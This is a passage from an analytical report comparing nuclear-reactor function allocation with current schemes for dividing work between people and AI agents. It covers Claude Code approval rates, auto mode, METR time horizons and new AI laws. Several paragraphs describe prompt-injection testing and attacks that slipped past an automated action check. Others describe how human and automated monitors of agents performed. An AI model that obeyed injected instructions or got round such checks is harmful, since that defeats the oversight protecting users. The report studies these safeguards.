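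Staffing prompted the change. The older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators, while Part 53 lets each company propose its own. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained that it could not judge a staffing plan without knowing what the operators would do. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted the less specific wording of the older rules and argued that fixed requirements would stop companies from keeping up with the state of the art. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted the requirement deleted and complained that the rules contained no clear standard for passing. The NRC kept the requirement, but expects to do little additional human factors review for plants that can stay safe with hardly any human help.

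Part 53 therefore gives companies a commercial reason to allocate functions carefully, because if they want to employ fewer operators, they have to show what will do the operators' former work. The same incentive could bias the analysis, since a company that has already decided on a small crew will want an allocation that leaves the crew little to do.

### Four kinds of performer

*Development of a New Methodology for Function Allocation in Small Modular Reactors*, a conference paper by Kim and Kim (May 2026), presents the most direct descendant of the 1983 procedure. Its method divides the work among people, automation, passive systems and inherent safety characteristics.

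Their first stage has 13 steps, and they added or modified four of them. Designers begin by asking whether an inherent characteristic can achieve the function. If not, they ask whether automation or a passive system is mandatory, and then whether a person is mandatory. For the functions that remain, they analyse the mental work involved, divide the function if necessary, and consider which performer they prefer. The last step separates automation from passive systems.

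In the second stage, designers check whether the chosen performer can feasibly do the work. If it can't, they divide or redefine the function, or look for different equipment. If it can, they specify its role and any work left for people. A person's role can be primary (doing work essential to the function), monitoring, or backup if something else fails. They then specify the automated support operators will need in each role.

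They record the result on a worksheet with nine parts. Kim and Kim print it blank, so the entries below are invented.

| Part of the worksheet | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Function | Remove heat after shutdown |
| 2. Subsystem | Cooling loop and its valves |
| 3. Plant state | Emergency shutdown |
| 4. Basis | No inherent characteristic is sufficient; a passive system is mandatory |
| 5. Level of automation | Fully automatic |
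| 6. Control requirement | Keep the core below its temperature limit |
| 7. Role of automation, passive system or inherent characteristic | Warm water rises and cooler water replaces it, without a pump |
| 8. Operator role | Primary: none. Monitoring: check temperature and flow. Backup: open a second valve if the flow is too low |
| 9. Automated support | Monitoring: warn of falling flow. Backup: show which valve to open |

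The worksheet makes monitoring and backup hard to overlook, which is an improvement on a chart that only places the function under "machine". However, it has no obvious place for maintenance, and none of its three operator roles covers a maintenance worker. Dickerson and colleagues point out that a worker who leaves a valve in the wrong position after a test can disable a passive cooling system long before anyone needs it.

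The line between passive systems and inherent characteristics, two of the four performers, is also blurred. Dickerson and colleagues list natural circulation, the movement of water in the example, among the forces that passive systems use, but they call it an inherent characteristic when describing an accident later in the same article. Two teams could therefore put the same cooling loop in different categories and follow different routes through the 13 steps. That might do no harm if the operators ended up with the same duties.

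A larger concern is that the 13 steps omit the 1983 check for cognitive support. Kim and Kim's second stage assigns people monitoring duties instead, but Pulliam and colleagues thought monitoring alone was not enough. The new method may therefore be weaker on this point, even though it is intended for plants where operators mostly monitor.

Kim and Kim show on paper that the old procedure can be extended to four performers, but they report no trial on a real design. Designers do not yet know how long the extended procedure takes, whether two teams using it would agree, or whether it would change anything in a reactor.

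### Is the outside reviewer the reason?

Nuclear power may be the exception because an outside reviewer can withhold approval. But nuclear plants also take a long time to design, have large budgets and perform much the same functions from one plant to the next, and any of these might make formal allocation easier.

Long projects and large budgets are not enough by themselves for formal allocation to take hold. The nuclear industry had both in 1983, when Pulliam and colleagues complained that it neglected allocation. Combat aircraft programs also had both, and the Air Force panel found no systematic method in use there.

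The stability of a reactor's functions is a more serious rival explanation. Every reactor has to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive material, so a company can reuse much of its analysis. The NRC allows less analysis where a new plant resembles an earlier one. This similarity reduces the work, but it also makes it easier for engineers to believe that no analysis is necessary, as those observed by Tomiyama and colleagues tended to. Stability probably helps companies meet an existing requirement, but does less to explain why they would begin formal allocation without one.

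A reviewer gives a company a more direct reason to do an allocation study. Suppose the study costs $300,000, and leaving it out adds a 10% chance of a one-month delay that would cost the company $10 million. Skipping the study then costs $1 million on average, so the company should do the study even if it expects to learn nothing.

Defence procurement shows that a written requirement is not enough to ensure function allocation is done. Military regulations also called for it, yet BioTechnology could not find a single systematic case. The armed forces could in principle have refused a design that lacked the analysis, but they were also the customer, and a refusal would have delayed equipment they wanted. This may be why Army officials often postponed or waived planning for the people a system would need. The NRC does not need the reactor, so its independence may matter as much as its power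 to refuse a design.

The comparison is imperfect because BioTechnology looked for systematic use, while the nuclear evidence consists mainly of documents that companies submitted. A search for documents might have found plenty in defence, and a search for systematic use might find much less in the nuclear industry. The dates differ too. Between 1983 and the first NUREG-0711, companies were still learning from Three Mile Island and computers were giving them more functions to allocate, so some might have begun to analyse allocation anyway.

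A better test would follow one company that sells the same reactor in several countries. If it wrote an allocation analysis only where the regulator demanded one, outside review would be the likely cause. For now, outside review best explains why companies produce these documents. This explanation fits both General Electric's statement of purpose and the industry's resistance to putting specific requirements into law.

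### Does the review change anything?

An outside reviewer could improve allocations without rejecting any, because designers may think harder about a choice they know they will have to defend. The NRC also tries to fix divided responsibility. It wants the applicant's human factors team to have the authority to stop the use of a faulty display or procedure until someone fixes it. It also wants applicants to write human factors requirements into every relevant subcontract and check that subcontractors meet them.

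The review of the allocation document is probably less demanding than a later step, when the company has to test the equipment, software, procedures and operators together. If the operators can't keep up, the company has to assess the problem and correct it if it is important. The test provides much better evidence than a written justification because it is based on what people do. But it comes late, when rewriting a procedure or adding an alarm is usually cheaper than changing the allocation.

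NuScale's documents offer a small clue about the effect of the review. The rule that certified its reactor, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lists the version of each document that the NRC relied on. The concept of operations had reached its third revision by May 2019, and the style guide for displays and controls its fourth by December. The report on function allocation was still the original from December 2016, so any changes the reviewers requested in those years did not lead NuScale to reissue it.

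That is consistent with a review that only documents allocations, but also with a good allocation that needed no correction, or with changes that NuScale recorded elsewhere. The original report may even have been better because its authors expected the NRC to read it. Revision numbers aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

The required contents of a results report don't settle the question either. Companies have to explain their method, list the final allocations and justify each one, but the NRC doesn't require them to list the alternatives they rejected. A company that decided first and found reasons afterwards could submit much the same report as one that compared several options.

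Part 53 has a stricter rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements* states that a function allocation "must be used" to ensure that the design assigns safety functions to suitable combinations of people, equipment and physical properties. To enforce this, the NRC would need to see what a company had considered before it chose the equipment. Dated records of rejected options would be good evidence. Researchers could also use them to count how many functions moved between people and machines because of the analysis or the review. Nobody appears to have published such a count for any licensed reactor.

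## How is work divided between people and AI agents today?

Since 2025, researchers and at least one government have published formal schemes for dividing work between people and AI agents. In the products people use, the division depends largely on permission settings, which determine what an agent may do without approval, what needs approval and what the software blocks. There is much better evidence about how people use these settings than about whether anyone uses the schemes.

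### Four published schemes

The schemes differ widely in what they allocate, as four examples show. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts whole agents by how much is left to the user. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) charts tasks by how much workers want them automated and how well AI can do them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how a person or an agent should hand over parts of a job. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), provides guidance for organisations.

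| Scheme | What it allocates | Main criteria | Who decides | Documented use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | A whole agent | How far the user has to be involved | The developer, perhaps with an outside certifier | Other frameworks borrow the levels |
| Shao and colleagues | A task within an occupation | Workers' wishes and AI's capability | Nobody directly; the ratings are advice to developers and investors | The researchers' own survey |
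| Tomašev and colleagues | A piece of a larger task | Eleven characteristics, including how easily someone can check the result | Whoever delegates, which may be an agent | A later paper builds on the proposal |
| IMDA | A use case, then particular actions | The likelihood and impact of harm | The organisation deploying the agent | Case studies from companies |

### Levels for a whole agent

To illustrate their levels, Feng and colleagues imagine a user who wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

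| Level | User's role | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can request changes but not take over |
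| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues keep the AI model and its tools the same at every level to show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Price's matrix does not include this choice, which designers make later.

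The levels resemble the NRC's five, but a reactor's designers pick a level for each function, while Feng and colleagues assign one level to a whole agent. An agent that edits files freely but asks before it sends an email doesn't fit any single level neatly. Airlines had the same trouble with their hierarchy of cockpit automation.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates. An outside body would examine the developer's evidence, test the agent and state the highest level at which it may operate with its current tools and surroundings. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

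To find an agent's level, evaluators would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add help in stages until it reached that rate. The least help it needed would set its level. This undoes some of the separation between autonomy and capability. An agent that never asks anyone anything but gets half its tasks wrong would fall short on its own, so evaluators might place it at level 3, below a more accurate agent that also works alone. A buyer would learn from the level how much help the agent needs, but not that it never asks for help.

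### What workers want and what AI can do

Shao and colleagues took 844 computer-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For example, credit analysts judge the risk of a loan from financial statements. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. For each task, at least two of 52 AI experts rated how well current AI could do it. The two ratings divide the tasks into four zones.

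| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers want automation | "Green light": a good candidate for agents | "R&D opportunity": worth researching |
| Workers do not want it | "Red light": proceed with caution | "Low priority" |

Like the 1983 matrix, this chart rates what AI could do separately from what workers wanted. Keeping the ratings separate was worthwhile because they were only weakly correlated (0.17).

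The machine axis is much the same on both charts, but the human axis has changed. Pulliam and colleagues rated how well people perform a function, while Shao and colleagues rate how much people want to be rid of it. If people enjoy a task but do it badly, and AI does it well, the 1983 matrix would assign it to the machine, but the new chart would give it a red light. A low rating on both axes used to mean that designers should redesign the function. Now it means that AI can't do the task and workers don't want it to, though the workers may be doing it very well.

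In the 1983 procedure, worker preferences mostly came in after the ratings. The chart gives them an axis, which makes them much harder to ignore. But a hospital deciding whether a person or an AI agent should check prescriptions would also need to know which makes fewer mistakes, and the chart doesn't rate that.

Workers' average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. On a separate five-point scale of human involvement, workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, as their ratings of capability scored 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

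Shao and colleagues used the chart to examine investment rather than to allocate work. They had an AI model match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks those companies seemed to be automating, and 41.0% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers did not want automation.

### Handing work over in pieces

Tomašev and colleagues describe how a person or an agent can delegate a job that is too big to hand over whole. The delegator divides the job into pieces, looks for someone or something able to do each one, agrees terms, monitors progress and checks the result. They list eleven characteristics of a job to consider, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, how much sensitive information the job involves and how far success is a matter of taste.

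Their main rule for dividing the job is that the delegator should hand over a piece only if there is a precise way to check it, and otherwise divide it again. For example, "list venues with 200 seats for under $5,000" is much easier to check than "find a good venue for the conference." Pulliam and colleagues also split functions, but did so when the parts suited different performers.

The rule doesn't guarantee a good result, because every venue on the list could pass the check and still be a bad place for a conference. Some tasks also remain a matter of taste even after they are split, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a person usually has to keep giving feedback on a request such as designing a compelling logo.

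Agents could hold standing permission for routine, easily reversed actions. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare, they would get access only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of a task would pass on only the permissions that part requires.

The delegator can also reassign work partway through, for example when a check fails, costs rise or an agent stops responding. This is dynamic allocation in which the delegator triggers the change, which answers the old complaint that nobody had settled who should. The delegator may itself be an agent, and it may assign work to people, whereas none of the older methods put a machine in charge of the allocation. Tomašev and colleagues note that researchers have linked stress and worse jobs to the software that assigns work to ride-hailing drivers, and they criticise current practice for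 ignoring the welfare of the people who receive the work.

They exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, because arranging the delegation could take more effort than the task is worth. This exemption is sensible, given how much work the earlier procedures took.

The framework is a proposal, and being cited doesn't mean it has been tested. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), for example, extends it with a method for transferring authority while agents are working, but wrongly describes the original as a comprehensive empirical study.

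### Singapore's guidance and a company that scored its tickets

Singapore released the first version of its governance framework for AI agents on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May revision incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

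Under the guidance, an organisation first judges how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The potential harm depends on factors such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone could reverse its actions. The likelihood rises if the task is complex or the agent reads material from outside the organisation. IMDA gives no weights or formula for combining these factors.

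The organisation then limits the agent's tools and decides when a person must approve an action. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and at any limits users set, such as a maximum purchase price. It prefers technical restrictions to written instructions, so an agent that should not use a tool should have no access to it.

The most detailed example in the guidance comes from Dayos, a company that sells automation software. Before replacing its own system for IT requests with an agent, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

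| Share of requests | Examples | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the person who made the request confirms; a reviewer regularly audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | People |

This is formal function allocation in a working system. Dayos used stated criteria to allocate the work before the agent went live. BioTechnology's researchers could not find anyone doing this across a whole military system, but Dayos's job was also much smaller than designing a cockpit or a control room.

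The categories still leave room for judgment. Access requests are in the first group, but "permission modifications" are in the last, and granting someone access usually means modifying a permission. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study has no error rates from before or after the change, so it is weak evidence that the scored scheme improved anything. It is good evidence that a company used such a scheme, but it does not establish that Dayos did the scoring because of Singapore's guidance.

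### How do organisations decide?

Some of the schemes' adoption is one document borrowing from another. Singapore's guidance and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) both adapt Feng and colleagues' levels. This shows that other writers find the levels useful, but a company could publish a five-level policy and still let its programmers choose their own settings.

IMDA's other case studies describe decisions inside organisations. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents read tax documents and company reports and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. They run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and staff make the final decision. At PwC Singapore, agents draft sections of internal reports. One person is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the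 system, and the users review each draft. The older methods were hampered because nobody was responsible for the decision, and PwC's arrangement deals with that problem. But these companies contributed their cases to a government publication, so they probably take more care than most.

Surveys of organisations are scarce. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. This finding doesn't show how organisations decided on these arrangements. There seems to be no survey of how many organisations use a written scheme, who approves an agent's permissions, or how often those permissions change after a problem. Such a survey would need to collect documents as well as answers, since the engineers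 Eckert interviewed described a method they had in fact given up.

### Permission settings and approvals

Usage data can show what people let agents do in practice, regardless of their policies. The best figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In its first study, Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models.

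At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust. That is plausible, but anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was an unusually heavy user, and such users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start.

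In the wider sample, about 80% of actions came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000 actions) seemed irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications and sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because it is harder to approve each step when a task has many.

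Approving requests on this scale is a large part of the job. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

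A 97% approval rate does not prove that people were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same ambiguity affects IMDA's advice to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and to treat a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Researchers have to know which requests were dangerous to distinguish careful approval from habit.

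Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that examines each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

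| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The four counts follow from the totals that Anthropic reports. In this test, keeping the person as well as the check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if agents can run longer without stopping. But real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to close the gap.

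The experiment also leaves out false alarms, which any comparison of detectors should include. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but that figure doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

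### A new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own working environment. When it blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to asking for approval. The check should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

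Anthropic had therefore moved the approval of each action from people to a machine after comparing how well they performed it. The Fitts list is based on the same kind of comparison, but its users seldom had such measurements. The result also agrees with Fitts and colleagues' opinion that people are poor monitors. None of the four published schemes includes a measurement of human performance, though several rely on human approval as a safeguard.

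Simon Willison, who writes about AI software, agrees that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document it will read. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex, a rival coding agent from OpenAI, with its own automatic review. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a separate set of attacks, and Anthropic's check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

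In auto mode, people still set the goal, answer questions, and review plans and finished work. They seem much more attentive to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. The rejections show that people read plans and respond to them, but not that they catch 39% of bad plans, since some rejections must be changes of mind or matters of taste.

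Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. A user can switch from the default mode with a keystroke, and an administrator can fix the mode for a whole organisation. The company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

### Changes during the work

Users also change the division of work without changing the settings. In Anthropic's first study, newer users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. The more experienced users interrupted more often though they approved fewer actions individually, and Anthropic concludes that they were watching and stepping in when necessary.

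The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The figures show that people stayed involved, but not that they noticed dangerous actions in time. Anthropic also did not measure whether users who had stopped approving each step still understood what the agent was doing, which Pulliam and colleagues would have wanted to know before reallocating the function.

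The agent also hands decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, and to get approval only 11% of the time. Neither the user nor the designer had assigned those particular choices to a person in advance. The allocation happened during the task, as it does when a pilot takes back control during a descent, except that here the machine often starts the exchange.

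Most of this evidence concerns software, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample. A lawyer who has to check a contract drafted by an agent line by line may divide the work differently.

### Why is it hard to rate the machine?

Whichever scheme an organisation uses, someone has to judge what the agent can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, seem the obvious basis for that judgement. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index and has also tried AI models on its own staff's work.

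*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. But when people graded the models' output on Epoch's own tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A manager who used the index as the machine rating would have put both models at the same point on Price's matrix.

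The previous versions had shown the opposite pattern. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks. Lee also shows that the single index score conceals differences between fields, since GPT-6 Astra led because of its record score in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

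Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Real tasks, such as planning a research project, also require a model to gather background information itself.

Tests on realistic work don't produce one agreed ranking either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because they cover different work. An organisation therefore has to rate agents on its own tasks, function by function, much as Pulliam and colleagues expected engineers to do.

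Tasks also have to be re-rated as models improve, whereas an engineer in 1983 could rate a valve controller once and expect the rating to last for years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The expert ratings in Shao and colleagues' chart are more than 18 months old, so some tasks in its "R&D opportunity" zone probably belong under "green light" by now.

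How much a rating matters depends on how managers plan to use the agent. None of the six models in Hong's November test met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If managers require that standard before an agent can work alone, the 17-point gap doesn't affect their decision, because neither leading model qualifies. But the gap could determine whether an agent saves any time when it writes a first draft for a person to correct.

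## What does the record predict for AI agent schemes?

Designers neglected the older methods, and organisations may neglect agent schemes too if enough of the same obstacles remain. Three conditions have changed since 1983. Organisations can change an agent's permissions in minutes, software logs record what the agent did, and an AI model can fill in an allocation worksheet cheaply.

### Which obstacles have gone?

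| Reason for past disuse | What has changed | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing data | Logs can record actions, approvals and corrections | Logs seldom show whether an approved action was right |
| Equipment settled the allocation first | An administrator can withdraw a permission | Vendors choose the defaults, and organisations rearrange staff around them |
| Designers knew too little early on | Teams can try an agent on real work first | A short trial may contain no rare failures |
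| Functions interact | Teams can correct a bad combination sooner | Automation still changes the work people do |
| Nobody owned the decision | Very little | Vendor, administrator and user can all set permissions |
| The effort brought its user no return | An AI model can draft the analysis | Someone has to check the draft and act on it |

Permissions are easy to change, which removes the most serious obstacle but also weakens the case for a detailed method. Pulliam and colleagues wanted a procedure because nuclear designers couldn't learn by trial and error as the early carmakers had. A company that lets an agent answer routine emails can read a week's replies and withdraw the permission if they are bad, so it has little reason to work through 19 steps first.

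Analysis in advance is still worthwhile when nobody can undo a mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. Some allocations are also hard to reverse even when the setting that introduced them is easy to change. A company that replaces its invoice clerks with an agent can switch the agent off in a minute, but may need months to hire and train new clerks.

Logs supply some of the performance data that the 1983 panels lacked, but they are least informative about rare failures. If an agent makes 100 changes to a live system without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If those changes take three months and the company replaces the model every three months, it can't narrow the estimate much before the model changes. The old model's results are still some evidence about the new one, but the company has to guess how much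 weight to give them.

Fast drafting mostly moves the work from writing to checking. If an AI model fills in worksheets for 300 functions in an hour, a specialist who spends ten minutes checking each one still needs 50 hours. OpenAI had a similar problem with mathematics in October 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three AI-written manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others.

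The worksheet also calls for judgment, which models do worse at than coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and when models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. The newest models were close to METR's standard for designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. For now, an AI draft of the worksheet is probably more reliable on which tools an agent can reach than on how much weight to give the quality of a clerk's job.

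### How quickly do ratings go out of date?

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for a year, horizons would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

Suppose a software company draws up an allocation table when its agent's horizon is four hours. It gives the agent every type of job within the horizon and gives people the rest. (The jobs are invented.)

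| Job | Time a skilled person needs | When it comes within the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a small bug | 2 hours | Already within it |
| Add a feature | 6 hours | After about 2 months |
| Redesign a component | 20 hours | After about 8 months |
| Rewrite the program | 60 hours | After about 14 months |

After a year the horizon would be about 40 hours, and two of the three entries that give work to people would contradict the company's rule. In general, the horizon reaches a job *k* times its current length after 3.6 × log₂(*k*) months.

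These dates depend heavily on how fast horizons double. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. At that pace, horizons would grow only 3.3-fold in a year, and the 20-hour job would come within range after 16 months instead of eight.

The lengths of the time horizons are less certain than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move every date in the table by more than four months. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

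The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between length and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so it increased much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. A company with many short jobs in its table might find that most of those entries go out of date at about the same time.

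Anthropic's work suggests that an allocation can change within months. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure is approximate because Claude produced some of the ratings behind it, but an allocation table written in February would have been wrong about much of the work by August.

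The human ratings can also go out of date, since people who no longer do a job may lose the skill. A table would last longer if it recorded each allocation with the condition under which it holds. For example, an entry that reads "Agent handles refunds" may be wrong after the next update. The company would know when to reconsider it if the entry read "Agent handles refunds under $50 while a weekly sample shows fewer than one error in 200."

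### Does a longer horizon justify more authority?

A longer horizon doesn't by itself justify giving an agent more authority, because it is measured at a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable for many jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can safely act alone. In its example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could therefore tell little from a task's length about which third it belonged to.

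The success rate needed for unsupervised work depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a failed change to a company's main database costs $100,000, an engineer's review costs $50, and the review catches only one failure in ten. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, review prevents an average of $500 in losses per change. It pays for itself until the agent succeeds 99.5% of the time. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, and the estimates would be more sensitive to faulty tasks.

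METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Figures from OpenAI's own research show lower reliability on messier work. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

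*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even a much smaller gap would be a good reason not to base an agent's permissions on a benchmark.

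Agents' reliability also varies by task within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A single autonomy level would be too low for the checks or too high for the coding. This supports the old practice of rating functions separately, despite its other faults.

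Managers can use all of an agent's capability without giving it full authority. In an Anthropic example described by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A more capable Claude might repair harder faults, and the company could still reserve the final decision for the engineer.

### Do the new laws create a reviewer?

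If nuclear companies write allocation documents because an outside reviewer checks them, new AI laws might lead companies to write similar documents for AI agents. However, none of these laws requires a function-by-function allocation, including the three that come closest.

| Law | Whom it covers | Who checks | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue | An independent auditor, every year | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
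| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the same large developers | A state office, without a compulsory annual audit | 1 January 2027 |
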